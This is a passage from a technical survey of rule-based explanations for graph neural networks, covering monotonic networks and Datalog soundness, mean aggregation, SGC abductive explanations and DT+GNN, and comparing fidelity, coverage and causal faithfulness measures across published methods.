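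They then retrained the networks and set every negative weight to zero after each training step:

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary weights | Accuracy, non-negative weights | Planted rules sound with non-negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| WN-hier | 98.9% | 98.8% | 100% |
| WN-superhier | 99.7% | 99.7% | 98% |
| FB-hier | 92.2% | 97.5% | 54% |
| FB237v1 | 68.4% | 75.0% | none planted |
| NELLv1 | 60.4% | 91.9% | none planted |
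| WN18RRv1 | 94.0% | 95.2% | none planted |
| WN-hier_nmhier | 89.0% | 66.9% | 52% |
| WN-cup_nmhier | 83.3% | 62.7% | 50% |

The restriction cost almost nothing on the first six datasets and often helped. The gains on the three benchmarks may partly reflect the choice of threshold, because the validation data contained few cases that the networks could predict at all. The last two datasets also contain planted rules with exceptions, such as "R(x, y) and not S(y, z) → T(x, y)", which a monotonic network cannot express. Their negative examples include cases chosen to penalise networks that ignore the exception, so the loss of more than 20 points probably overstates the cost on typical data. (The last column counts only the planted rules without exceptions.)

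A compromise is to set only the smallest weights to zero, until a chosen share of the output units is increasing or stable. On WN-hier_nmhier, stopping at the first such unit reduced accuracy from 89.0% to 79.5%, and none of the planted rules was sound. Continuing until just over half the units were increasing or stable reduced accuracy to 69.6%, and 30% of the planted rules were sound.

Morris and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is doubtful evidence that a network has learned the underlying rules. But soundness is an extreme standard. A rule that agrees with the network on every realistic graph is unsound if it fails on one with hundreds of contrived neighbours, and it looks the same in the counts as a rule that fails constantly. Morris and colleagues suggest relaxed definitions of soundness as future work.

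### Exact programs with negation

The negative result covers only rules without negation. In *Bridging Max Graph Neural Networks and Datalog with Negation*, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau show that rules with negation can exactly describe any network with maximum aggregation, whatever the signs of its weights. This is possible because maximum aggregation is bounded, so each hidden unit can take only finitely many values.

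The construction uses a separate predicate for every possible value of every unit, for example "unit 3 of layer 1 equals 0.7 at x". The rules for the next layer describe how these values combine. A rule stating that the maximum of a unit over the neighbours is 0.7 requires that a neighbour has the value 0.7 and that no neighbour has a higher one. The second condition needs negation.

This gives every hidden predicate an exact rule, but the program is very large. With 14 labels and one relation, a node has 2¹⁴ possible label sets and the maximum has 2¹⁴ possible results, so each first-layer unit needs at least 268 million rules. Extracting the full program proved impractical in the experiments, so Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau extract only the rules needed to derive a single prediction. This took 8 to 37 seconds and produced 48 to 1,127 rules, depending on the dataset. They acknowledge that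 explanations of this size are hard to interpret.

The rules still refer to hidden values. If the weights are non-negative, one can delete all the negated conditions and substitute the rules into each other until only input facts remain, which produces an exact grounding in Datalog. The paper provides no such step for networks with negative weights.

### Mean aggregation

A network that averages over neighbours can be non-monotonic even if its weights are non-negative, because a new neighbour can lower the average. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) determines which rules can be sound for such networks.

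Suppose the rule "a nitrogen with at least two oxygen neighbours → P" is sound. The condition still holds if we attach any number of unlabelled neighbours to the nitrogen, so the network must still predict P even as the share of oxygens among the neighbours approaches zero. Because the network is continuous and its threshold test is "at least t", it must also predict P when the share is exactly zero. The oxygen requirement is therefore unnecessary, because the simpler rule "a nitrogen with at least one neighbour → P" is also sound.

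The same argument applies to a large class of rules without negation. Any sound rule in this class follows from sound rules that mention only the node's own labels and whether it has a neighbour through certain relations. Running the network on a node with the required labels and a single unlabelled neighbour is enough to check one of these simple rules.

The result depends on whether the threshold test uses a strict inequality. For the predicate "the share of oxygen neighbours is above 0", the rule "has an oxygen neighbour" is sound, but "has a neighbour" is not. Morris and Horrocks point out that a strict inequality leads to entirely different results, so their theorem does not apply to hidden predicates of the form "above τ".

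For individual predictions, they build a longer rule from the node's own neighbourhood:

1. Write down the labels of the node.
2. For each relation, require distinct neighbours that match the observed ones.
3. Limit the number of neighbours through that relation to the observed number.
4. Describe each neighbour in the same way, down to the depth of the network.

For the nitrogen in nitromethane and a one-layer network, this gives the rule "a nitrogen with one carbon and two oxygen neighbours, and no more than three neighbours in total". The rule is always sound, because extra labels can only raise the network's values and the limit in step 3 prevents extra neighbours from diluting the average. But it is little more than a copy of one neighbourhood, so its coverage may be tiny.

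Morris and Horrocks tested these explanations on LUBM, a dataset about universities. The neighbourhood rules had 25 conditions on average. Looking for a simple sound rule first, and using the neighbourhood rule only if there was none, reduced the average to 11. On average, 22 of 1,990 correct predictions had no simple sound rule, but each of these still had its neighbourhood rule, which is sound.

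The rules average 11 conditions, but probably very few are close to that length. None of the simple rules found for LUBM had more than three conditions. If the 1,968 short explanations all came from that list, the other 22 would need over 700 conditions each for the average to reach 11. Rules that long are possible for nodes with very many neighbours, such as universities.

Some of the sound rules were absurd. One network had the rule "everything is a publication", which arose because publications in LUBM have no incoming edges. Another network's rules implied that every adviser is an assistant professor. A third faulty rule was that all graduate students are research assistants. The network had also learned the converse, which is sensible. On average, two rules on LUBM and 29 on FB237v1 had no conditions. The LUBM networks' test accuracy of 91.5% would not have revealed these problems.

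A network can also be highly accurate without having the right rule. On WN-sym, which contains planted rules of the form "R(x, y) → R(y, x)", the mean networks with non-negative weights reached 100% accuracy but had fewer than one sound simple rule on average, because the theorem allows almost no rules of this form to be sound. In the 2024 experiments on the same dataset, all the planted rules were sound for sum networks with non-negative weights. Morris and Horrocks suggest that maximum or sum aggregation may be preferable when someone needs provable rules.

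### Scoring pairs of nodes

The networks described so far can predict a relation between two nodes only if the nodes already occur together in some fact. Many systems instead compute a vector for each node and feed pairs of vectors to a scoring function. RESCAL, for example, scores the relation R between nodes with vectors a and b as aᵀM_R b, where M_R is a learned matrix. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) extends the soundness check to such systems.

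RESCAL becomes monotonic if M_R has no negative entries, and similar restrictions work for DistMult, TuckER and NAM. Such restrictions cannot make TransE monotonic. TransE measures the distance between a + r and b, where r is a learned vector, and increasing an entry of a can increase or decrease that distance, depending on b. If the GNN and the scoring function are both monotonic, one can check a rule on a few small graphs as before.

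The design of a scoring function can force a system to have unwanted rules. DistMult gives (a, b) and (b, a) the same score, so if "x wrote y" follows from some condition, "y wrote x" does too. Maximum aggregation causes a similar problem for rules that link two nodes through a third, such as "z is a parent of x, and y is a brother of z → y is an uncle of x". The network computes the vectors of x and y separately, and these vectors do not record whether x's parent is also the person whose brother is y. The rule can therefore be sound only if the much broader rule "x has a parent, and y is somebody's brother → y is an uncle of x" is also sound.

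With maximum aggregation and RESCAL, non-negative weights reduced accuracy from 92.7% to 88.6% on WN-hier but raised it from 58.8% to 91.0% on FB237v1. Between 40% and 92% of the planted rules were sound, depending on the dataset and the scoring function. NAM usually performed poorly under the restriction to non-negative weights, and its results on NELL show why a large number of sound rules can be a bad sign. There, 970 of the 980 possible rules with one condition were sound because the system predicted almost everything. Its recall was 100%, but its precision was 52% and its accuracy 53%.

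### Guaranteed explanations and a fitted global rule

Simple graph convolution (SGC) is a GNN without ReLU or any other non-linear step between its layers. It averages features over the graph K times and then applies a linear classifier. The score of class c at node v is therefore a plain sum:

score(v, c) = sum over nodes u and features j of a(v, u) · θ(j, c) · X(u, j)

X(u, j) is 1 if node u has feature j and 0 otherwise, a(v, u) is the influence of u on v through the graph, and θ(j, c) is the weight of feature j for class c. In a network of scientific papers, for instance, u could be a cited paper and j a word in it.

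*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) uses this sum to find abductive explanations. An abductive explanation is a set of inputs that guarantees the prediction, but would no longer do so if any input were removed. Here the inputs are node–feature pairs, such as "paper 12 contains the word *neural*".

Suppose there are two classes, and four pairs contribute +5, +3, +3 and −4 to the predicted class's lead over its rival. If we keep only the first pair, in the worst case the two 3s disappear and the −4 remains. The lead is still 5 − 4 = 1, so the first pair is sufficient. The two 3s are also sufficient together, since 3 + 3 − 4 = 2, but neither 3 is sufficient alone. The algorithm tries to drop the pairs one at a time in a fixed order. If it tries the 5 first, it returns the two 3s, and if it tries the 3s first, it returns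 the 5. Neither answer contains a superfluous pair, but the two 3s are not the shortest sufficient set.

The guarantee covers only the deletion of features that are present, although the paper describes it as holding for any setting of the remaining inputs. In the example, adding a word with a contribution of −8 would reverse the prediction even if all four pairs stayed. The graph also has to stay the same, because new edges would change a(v, u). An abductive explanation is therefore proved only for one node in one graph, unlike a sound Datalog rule.

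To get rules for the whole network, Cavalcante and Rocha replace individual nodes with their distances from the node v being explained. Their predicates have the form "feature j appears in v's explanation at a node k steps away". A decision tree fitted to data then predicts the SGC's output from these predicates. They acknowledge that the tree's rules are not guaranteed to hold.

They compared the trees with LogicXGNN on the same SGC models, with a maximum depth of 12 for both:

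| Dataset | Agreement with the SGC: new method | LogicXGNN | Rules: new method | LogicXGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes | 100% | 100% | 6 | 4 |
| Cora | 90.7% | 78.6% | 77 | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 76.6% | 72 | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 69.7% | 31 | 153 |

The comparison favors the new method, because its predicates already contain information about the SGC's prediction. With two classes, a feature that counts against the predicted class never appears in the explanation, since dropping it does not change the worst case. Any word that does appear must support the class the SGC predicted, so the tree can infer much of the prediction from which words are listed. With more classes the clue is weaker, but the explanation still depends on the predicted class. LogicXGNN's predicates contain no such clue, and its developers only outlined a version for classifying nodes.

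For the same reason, the rules are not fully grounded. To apply them to a new paper, someone has to run the SGC and compute the explanation, not just check which words occur in the papers it cites. By then, they already know the prediction. A tree trained on the plainer predicate "feature j is present k steps away" would show how much of the agreement remains without this clue.

The local explanations are guaranteed but often long. The median was 32 pairs on Cora and 292 on PubMed, where the longest had 45,288.

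### Networks with discrete states

In *DT+GNN*, Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022) avoid the problem of interpreting real-valued units by giving each node one of at most ten discrete states. They first train a GNN in which every layer ends by choosing a state for each node. They then record the inputs and outputs of each update and train a decision tree to replace it. A tree can ask three kinds of question:

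- Is the node in state s?
- Does it have more than a certain number of neighbours in state s?
- Does it have more neighbours in state s than in state t?

If the input states include "nitrogen" and "oxygen", a tree can assign a new state to nitrogens with more than one oxygen neighbour. That state has the exact rule N ∧ ◇≥2 O, and trees in later layers can refer to it. The first two kinds of question stay within graded modal logic. The third, like the comparison of oxygen with carbon neighbours, goes beyond first-order logic, but it is just as easy to read.

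The accuracies show where the simplification costs something:

| Dataset | GIN | Discrete states, before trees | With trees | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2motifs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MUTAG | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| BBBP | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IMDB-Binary | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Reddit-Binary | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

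Only Mutagenicity shows a clear loss, and most of it occurs when the trees replace the neural updates. Pruning removes questions that the network does not need, which reduced the total from 375 to 91 for Mutagenicity and from 141 to 13 for BA-2motifs. Even 91 questions spread over several layers are a lot to read, and expressing a late state in terms of atoms would require substituting one tree into another.

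DT+GNN replaces a conventional GNN instead of explaining one. Its rules are exact for the finished model, because that model consists of decision trees, but they need not describe a GIN with the same accuracy. Müller and colleagues found it hard to fit the first tree when nodes have many input features, as in Cora, where each node has 1,433.

The trees still revealed useful facts about the datasets. On BA-2motifs, the model classifies a graph as a house if at least five nodes are in a certain state and as a cycle otherwise, so it has no positive rule for cycles. Müller and colleagues also point out that every molecule in MUTAG contains a nitro group, so its presence cannot separate the two classes, whereas a simple rule that counts node degrees is right 89% of the time. This is a reason for caution about neurons described as nitro detectors in MUTAG networks, since that description alone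 cannot explain how such a neuron would help tell the classes apart.

In logical distillation, Pluska and colleagues (2024) train decision trees to imitate the original GNN, then read formulas in a counting logic off the trees. Morris and Horrocks note that these trees are not equivalent to the networks, so the formulas are not provably sound. The formulas describe the trees exactly, but one still has to measure how well they describe the GNN.

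## Coverage against faithfulness

When a formula approximates a hidden predicate, each node it misses lowers its coverage and each node it wrongly matches lowers its precision. Papers on GNN rules rarely report both for a hidden unit, and they use "coverage" and "fidelity" for several different measurements.

### Four meanings of coverage

| Cases counted | Out of | Context |
|---|---|---|
| activations where the rule is true | all activations of a unit | rules for single units |
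| graphs that the rules still assign to the right class when they may use only valid subgraphs | all graphs of that class | LogicXGNN, comparison of methods |
| cases that contain one particular example subgraph | all cases where a predicate is true | LogicXGNN, pictures of a predicate |
| graphs that activate at least one rule | all input graphs | INSIDE-GNN, choice of rules |

Geng and colleagues use the word in two of these senses. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues use it in the last one, because they want a small set of rules that together cover every graph.

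The four numbers can differ widely. Suppose half of a unit's activations occur at a nitrogen with one carbon and two oxygen neighbours. A picture of that neighbourhood then has a coverage of 50%, even if the formula printed beside it captures every activation. A rule that fires on any carbon applies to nearly every organic molecule, but it gives no information about nitro groups.

Most of these measures do not penalize a rule for being true too often. The class version can reveal the problem, but only when both classes are compared. For example, rules that put every molecule in class 1 have 100% coverage for class 1 and 0% for class 0.

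### The trade-off on one unit

The constructed nitro-like unit illustrates what coverage and faithfulness each leave out. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 atoms and the unit is active at 120 of them, of which 100 are nitrogens with at least two oxygen neighbours and 20 are phosphorus or sulfur atoms with four oxygen neighbours. Another 280 atoms, such as the carbons in carboxyl groups, have at least two oxygen neighbours but do not activate the unit.

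| Rule | Conditions | Precision | Coverage | Accuracy | Average of both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never active | 0 | undefined | 0 | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| at least 2 oxygen neighbours | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| nitrogen with at least 2 oxygen neighbours | 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 99.8% | 91.7% |
| the exact rule, which adds "or at least 4 oxygen neighbours" | 3 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy is the share of all atoms where the rule correctly predicts whether the unit is active. It is high for every rule because the unit is inactive at almost all atoms. A rule that never predicts an activation is more accurate than "at least two oxygen neighbours", which has an accuracy of 97.2% even though 70% of the activations it predicts are wrong.

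The last column averages the accuracy on active atoms and the accuracy on inactive ones, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. This shows how poor the rule that never fires is, but also reverses the order of the two middle rules. The 280 false hits lower the score only slightly because they are a small part of the 9,880 inactive atoms, while the 20 missed activations lower it more because they are a sixth of the active atoms. A score with class weights can therefore favour coverage over precision.

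Coverage and precision can also change with the mix of molecules in the dataset. With 100 active nitrogens and 900 active phosphorus atoms, the nitro rule would cover only 10% of the activations, but its precision would still be 1 because the rule is sound for this unit. The precision of "at least two oxygen neighbours" would rise to 0.78 with the same 280 false hits, although neither the rule nor the unit has changed.

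The exact rule avoids the trade-off, but it is longer, and for a trained unit it may be far too long to read. Rule length is therefore worth reporting alongside precision and coverage. Whether to give up precision or coverage for a shorter rule depends on its use. Someone who wants a guarantee that the unit fires whenever the rule holds needs precision, while someone looking for every molecule that might trigger the unit needs coverage.

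A decision tree's position on this trade-off changes as it grows. Suppose the tree first splits on whether an atom has at least two oxygen neighbours. Only 120 of the 400 atoms on the "yes" branch are active, so a tree that gives each branch its majority answer predicts "inactive" for every atom. Adding a split on whether the atom is nitrogen produces the nitro rule, and adding one on whether it has at least four oxygen neighbours produces the exact rule. Accuracy rises only from 98.8% to 99.8% and then 100%, while coverage rises from 0 to 0.83 and then 1.

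Geng and colleagues similarly report that LogicXGNN's class rules reach fairly high fidelity even when the tree is shallow. They present tree depth as a way to trade fidelity for simplicity. The worked example suggests caution, because when one answer is much more common than the other, a shallow tree can agree with the target in almost all cases and still miss most of the rare ones.

### Agreement with the unit and with the prediction

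A rule can agree with a hidden unit without agreeing with the network's final prediction, and vice versa. Xuanyuan and colleagues compare formulas with units, while LogicXGNN, GraphTrail and GLGExplainer compare class rules with predictions. A rule that matches a unit perfectly does not explain the prediction if the classifier gives that unit no weight.

Conversely, a class rule can hide errors about single predicates. Suppose a network calls a molecule mutagenic if it contains a nitro group or an amine group, and a class rule combines the two predicates in the same way. Of 100 molecules with a nitro group, 80 also have an amine group. If the grounding for "nitro group" is never true, it misses all 100, but the class rule still gives the right answer for 80 of them.

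### Data-grounded fidelity

GLGExplainer and GraphTrail originally measured agreement with the prediction before translating their concepts into subgraphs. Geng and colleagues introduced data-grounded fidelity to test the explanation that the user actually sees. For every test graph G, they evaluate the rules on the graph itself and compare the result with the network's class y(G):

Fid_D = Σ w(y(G)) · [r(G) = y(G)] / Σ w(y(G))

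Here r(G) is the class whose rule G satisfies. The bracket is 1 if the two classes match and 0 otherwise, and w is a weight that keeps small classes from counting too little. If G satisfies no class rule, or more than one, the case counts as wrong.

For example, a network puts 80 of 100 molecules in class 1 and 20 in class 0. Among the 80, only the class 1 rule holds for 60, both rules hold for 12, and neither holds for 8. Among the 20, the rules agree with the network on 10. Without weights, the fidelity is (60 + 10) / 100 = 70%. Weighting the classes equally gives (75% + 50%) / 2 = 62.5%.

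To evaluate GLGExplainer and GraphTrail, Geng and colleagues searched each graph for exact copies of the explanation subgraphs. A LogicXGNN predicate also counts as true if a neighbourhood of the right shape satisfies its grounding rule. The results are averages over three runs, in per cent:

| Dataset | GLGExplainer: concepts | GLGExplainer: data-grounded | GraphTrail: concepts | GraphTrail: data-grounded | LogicXGNN: data-grounded |
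|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes | 57.50 | 31.09 | 84.67 | 79.82 | 82.67 |
| BBBP | 52.50 | no rules | 97.17 | 50.00 | 85.32 |
| Mutagenicity | 62.16 | 38.98 | 73.90 | 65.93 | 81.36 |
| NCI1 | 58.09 | 9.61 | 68.70 | 60.04 | 73.81 |
| IMDB-Binary | 53.50 | 0.00 | 66.67 | 35.35 | 74.16 |

GraphTrail's fall from 97.17 to 50.00 on BBBP is the clearest evidence that an explanation can score well on concepts and still be useless. LogicXGNN beats the better of the other two methods by 21 percentage points on average. Its lead is large on BBBP and IMDB-Binary but under three points on BA-MultiShapes, where GraphTrail's results varied by more than that between runs.

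On three larger datasets, LogicXGNN scored 87.39 on Reddit discussion threads, 65.01 on networks of GitHub developers and 59.71 on networks around Twitch users. The other two methods did not finish within 12 hours. The separate runs listed for GitHub and Twitch average 64.0 and 56.8, slightly below the main results.

### What the scores leave open

Rules that always predict the same class get a score of 50 when two classes have equal weight, so some of these numbers look better or worse than they should. GraphTrail's rules describe only one class, so they still score 50 if their subgraphs never match, as happened on BBBP. LogicXGNN's 59.71 on Twitch is only about ten points better than a constant answer.

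GLGExplainer's scores below 50 have a different cause. It has a separate rule for each class, and every case where both rules hold or both fail counts as an error. LogicXGNN takes its rules from a single tree, so exactly one class always applies. The penalty is reasonable, since a user can't predict the network's output from an ambiguous explanation. But a score of 9.61 doesn't mean that GLGExplainer's rules contain less information than giving the same answer every time. The rules were also poor before grounding, with concept scores between 52.50 and 62.16.

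The class weights are harder to determine because Geng and colleagues do not report them. GraphTrail scored exactly 50.00 on BBBP in every run, which fits equal weights. LogicXGNN's score of 85.32 does not seem to fit, since its rules covered 47.86% of one BBBP class and 98.16% of the other, an average of 73.01. Its score would fit if every molecule counted equally and about a quarter belonged to the first class. Always predicting the larger class would then score about 75. However, the coverage figures may use classes based on the true labels rather than the network's predictions, so this comparison does not establish which weights were used.

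LogicXGNN's perfect fidelity scores are the least informative. On BA-MultiShapes it reached 100% fidelity for GraphSAGE and GAT, which both had an accuracy of 47.50%. Geng and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to limited expressive power. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) mention in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that all nodes in this dataset have the same input features. GAT and the usual form of GraphSAGE both average over neighbours, so every node gets the same vector and, after mean pooling, every graph gets the same prediction. A rule that always predicts that class is then perfectly faithful, even though the network has not learned to tell the classes apart. Class weights cannot correct this, because the network predicts only one class.

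*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) describes a related problem in which faithfulness measures become unreliable when a model predicts the majority class too often. On datasets other than BA-MultiShapes, LogicXGNN's fidelity ranged from 68.11 to 85.32 across four architectures. Those networks were at least 70% accurate, so this problem does not explain their fidelity scores.

The choice of tree depth also favours LogicXGNN. Geng and colleagues report the best result over several depths and do not describe choosing the depth on separate data, so some of the scores may be slightly too high. They also do not report the fidelity of LogicXGNN's rules before grounding, which would show how much fidelity its own translation into node attributes loses.

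The introduction gives GraphTrail's concept-level fidelity on Mutagenicity as 66%, but it is 73.90 in the detailed results. The data-grounded score is 65.93, which rounds to 66%. This weakens the introduction's example, which contrasts a 66% score with fragments that match nothing in the dataset. With equal class weights, fragments that never match would give a score of 50, so some of the fragments must have matched.

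*Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* reports that TreeX has agreement scores of 89.00 on BA-MultiShapes, 80.38 on Mutagenicity and 74.21 on NCI1. It copies LogicXGNN's scores of 82.67, 81.36 and 73.81 from the original paper. TreeX's formula has no class weights, and its scores varied by up to 8.41 points between runs. The comparison is therefore too loose to rank the two methods on the molecular datasets.

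### Coverage, validity and stability

Geng and colleagues add three measures of practical usefulness. Coverage has the class meaning described above. Validity is the share of explanation subgraphs that really occur as fragments in the dataset. Stability is the number of subgraphs found in all three runs, divided by the largest number found in any one run. All values are percentages:

| Measure | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | LogicXGNN |
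|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, Mutagenicity, class 0 | 6.11 | 0.00 | 80.06 |
| Coverage, Mutagenicity, class 1 | 75.03 | 78.48 | 82.58 |
| Coverage, BBBP, class 0 | no rules | 0.00 | 47.86 |
| Coverage, BBBP, class 1 | no rules | 0.00 | 98.16 |
| Validity, Mutagenicity | 100.00 | 61.90 | 100.00 |
| Validity, BBBP | no rules | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| Stability, Mutagenicity | 40.00 | 37.50 | 66.67 |
| Stability, BBBP | no rules | 20.00 | 60.00 |

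LogicXGNN does best overall, but its rules miss more than half of class 0 on BBBP, a weakness that is not apparent from the overall fidelity of 85.32.

LogicXGNN takes its example subgraphs directly from the data, so they are guaranteed to be 100% valid. This validity means that the subgraphs are chemically sensible, but it doesn't show that the network responds to them.

Stability is harder to interpret because each run also retrains the network. Faithful explanations should differ if the networks have learned different things, while a method that described only the dataset would be perfectly stable. Geng and colleagues measured stability with five or six concepts per class because LogicXGNN was almost perfectly stable with three, which would have made the comparison uninformative.

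They chose these measures over a human study for three reasons. Judging explanations in biochemistry takes expertise, which makes recruiting many participants difficult and expensive. Laypeople may find an explanation clear even when it is scientifically wrong. Differences in expertise and study design also make the results of such studies hard to reproduce.

These are good reasons not to ask laypeople which explanation they prefer, but weaker reasons for having no human test at all. A few chemists could read the rules and predict the network's output for new molecules, and their predictions could be checked whatever they thought of the explanations. The argument about expertise also applies less to film or discussion networks.

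### Editing the input

All the agreement scores above depend on which graphs are in the dataset. In a causal test, a researcher edits a graph so that the rule changes from true to false, or the reverse, and checks whether the unit changes with it. Edits that leave the rule's truth value the same are useful too, because the unit should then not change.

The table lists four such edits for the constructed nitro-like unit. The nitro rule is "a nitrogen with at least two oxygen neighbours", and the broad rule is "at least two oxygen neighbours".

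| Edit | Nitro rule | Broad rule | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a nitro group, an oxygen becomes a carbon | true → false | true → false | on → off |
| In a nitro group, the nitrogen becomes a carbon | true → false | true → true | on → off |
| In a phosphate, an oxygen becomes a carbon | false → false | true → true | on → off |
| In a phosphate, the phosphorus becomes a nitrogen | false → true | true → true | on → on |

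The nitro rule passes both tests on the nitro group and fails both on the phosphate. No single edit to nitromethane would have revealed the rule's error, so a causal test still depends on choosing good starting points. For this first-layer unit, one can avoid that choice by testing all 42,840 possible one-hop neighbourhoods, but deeper layers have far too many to test.

Testing one change at a time can also give the wrong answer. The unit's value is 2 at a nitrogen with three oxygen neighbours. Deleting any one of the three bonds lowers it to 1, so the unit stays on and each bond seems irrelevant, but deleting two turns it off. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about nitro groups, whose effect on a prediction can exceed the sum of the effects of the separate bonds. Redundant neurons cause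 the same problem inside the network.

*GNNInterpreter* (2022) reports a successful causal test. Its method generates graphs that a network assigns strongly to a class. Some of these graphs only partly matched the true motif, which suggested that the network was relying on incomplete evidence. The paper then tested the network on graphs built with misleading motifs, and the network wrongly put a large share of them in the class the explanation predicted. This is stronger evidence than agreement on test data, because the explanation correctly predicted mistakes on new inputs.

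What an experiment shows depends on which system it changes. In the TreeX experiment, removing one rule at a time lowers the score of the predicted class and raises the scores of the other classes. But this changes TreeX's reconstruction of the network's output. The original network has no such rule to remove, so the experiment shows how the reconstruction works.

### Sufficient and necessary explanations

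Most research on such tests evaluates subgraphs as explanations of single predictions. The usual measures are Fidelity+, which corresponds to the removal score reported for INSIDE-GNN as fidelity, and Fidelity−, which corresponds to the retention score reported as infidelity. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) uses the probability of sufficiency and the probability of necessity, both taken from causal inference, for the same purpose. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) extends the removal and retention tests to explanations of whole classes and uses the gap between the two scores as an overall measure.

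Likewise, a rule for a hidden predicate is sufficient if the predicate stays true whenever the rule's condition holds, whatever else changes. Over all possible graphs, this is soundness, or perfect precision. A rule is necessary if the predicate becomes false whenever the condition fails, which is perfect coverage. The nitro rule is sufficient but not necessary, because a phosphate also activates the unit.

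Even the terminology is inconsistent. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) first describes Fidelity+ as the effect of removing the important part, but then defines it in terms of keeping that part. It also lists a "characterization score", which combines Fidelity+ with 1 minus Fidelity− the way F1 combines precision and coverage.

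In a 2025 paper, Azzolin and colleagues prove that an explanation can look highly faithful under one set of edits and highly unfaithful under another. In one experiment, changing the edits reversed the ranking of two models, though the differences in score were small. When the edits included replacing the rest of the graph with part of another graph, the LECI model's explanations scored 81 for sufficiency and the GSAT model's scored 78. When the edits only removed random edges, LECI's scored 82 and GSAT's scored 84.

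They also prove that common necessity measures do not penalize irrelevant edges. If a measure deletes the whole explanation, it gives the same result whether the explanation contains one relevant edge or that edge and a hundred irrelevant ones. They instead delete a fixed number of the explanation's edges, so adding irrelevant edges makes it less likely that a relevant one is deleted. When the explanations for one model grew from 30% to 90% of the graph, the new score fell from 54 to 34, while an existing measure rose from 18 to 21.

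Their most surprising result concerns injective networks, which give different neighbourhoods different vectors. For these networks, the only strictly faithful explanation of a graph's prediction is the entire graph, and the only one for a node's prediction is its entire receptive field. The theorem is about any change in the predicted probabilities, whereas a hidden predicate has only two values, and many different neighbourhoods can lie on the same side of its threshold. A predicate can therefore have a short exact rule even when the full vector does not.

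A subgraph that reproduces the prediction can still be a poor explanation. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that the faithfulness of such a subgraph can be zero on some tasks. For example, if a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for the prediction, one group alone is a sufficient explanation. But removing that group doesn't change the prediction, so its necessity is zero, and so is its faithfulness, which is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity.

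*GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme failure. It studies self-explainable networks, in which one part selects a subgraph and another part predicts the class from that subgraph. In its example, the task is to decide whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node. The first part can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The second part predicts the class from the selected node's colour. The network's predictions are always correct, but its explanation contains none of the nodes that determine the class.

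Such explanations can arise in ordinary training, and people can also produce them deliberately to hide what a network uses. For one normally trained model with 100% accuracy on the red and blue graphs, Fidelity− rejected only 12% of explanations on average, while a new measure, the extension sufficiency test, rejected 59%. This test keeps the explanation, adds back different parts of the original graph, and measures the largest change in the prediction. It tries many combinations because each older measure allows only certain edits, and an unfaithful explanation can pass those.

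The new test also has limits. It may reject a faithful explanation because an edited graph is unlike anything in the training data. It also cannot detect irrelevant material in an explanation. On a text dataset, the test rejected none of one model's explanations, which were sufficient but uninformative because each was the entire graph.

Unusual inputs are a general problem for tests that edit graphs. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) therefore uses fidelity only to compare methods under the same edits. It keeps the graph's edges, shuffles node features within the graph, and averages the result over ten shuffles. The right edits for testing a claim about a hidden unit depend on which inputs the claim covers. An impossible molecule can refute a claim about every possible input, but it has little bearing on a claim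 about real molecules.

### From high fidelity to what a unit computes

Readers may see a high fidelity score and conclude that the rules state what the network's hidden units compute. That conclusion needs several premises:

1. The rules give the same class as the network on nearly all test graphs.
2. An uninformative rule could not have scored as well.
3. The agreement would continue on other graphs.
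4. If the class rules agree with the network, the grounding of each hidden predicate is also right.
5. A formula that is true exactly where a unit is active states what the unit computes.

The score directly supports only the first premise, and scores of 74% or 82% leave even that in doubt. The 100% scores on BA-MultiShapes show how an uninformative rule can succeed. Comparing each score with that of the best constant answer, and reporting each class separately, would solve most of this problem.

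The test data can't show that a rule agrees with a hidden unit on other graphs. The nitro rule may match the unit on every molecule in a dataset but fail on phosphates outside it. The explanation could be meant only for molecules like those in the dataset. This is reasonable if the explanation states that limit, but it then can't be used to predict how the network will treat new kinds of compounds.

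The step from classes to predicates is the weakest. Because the predicate p1 is redundant in LogicXGNN's Mutagenicity rules, any grounding for it would give the same fidelity. Errors in the non-redundant predicates will often change some predictions, but not always, as the example with nitro and amine groups shows.

Whether the last premise holds depends on what "computes" means. The rule "a nitrogen with at least two oxygen neighbours" is exactly right for a second-layer unit that computes h − g, where h is the nitro-like unit and g detects atoms with at least four oxygen neighbours. The rule is enough to predict when this unit fires, without knowing about h and g. But if an engineer removes g from the network, the unit will start to fire on phosphates, which nobody could have predicted from the rule alone.
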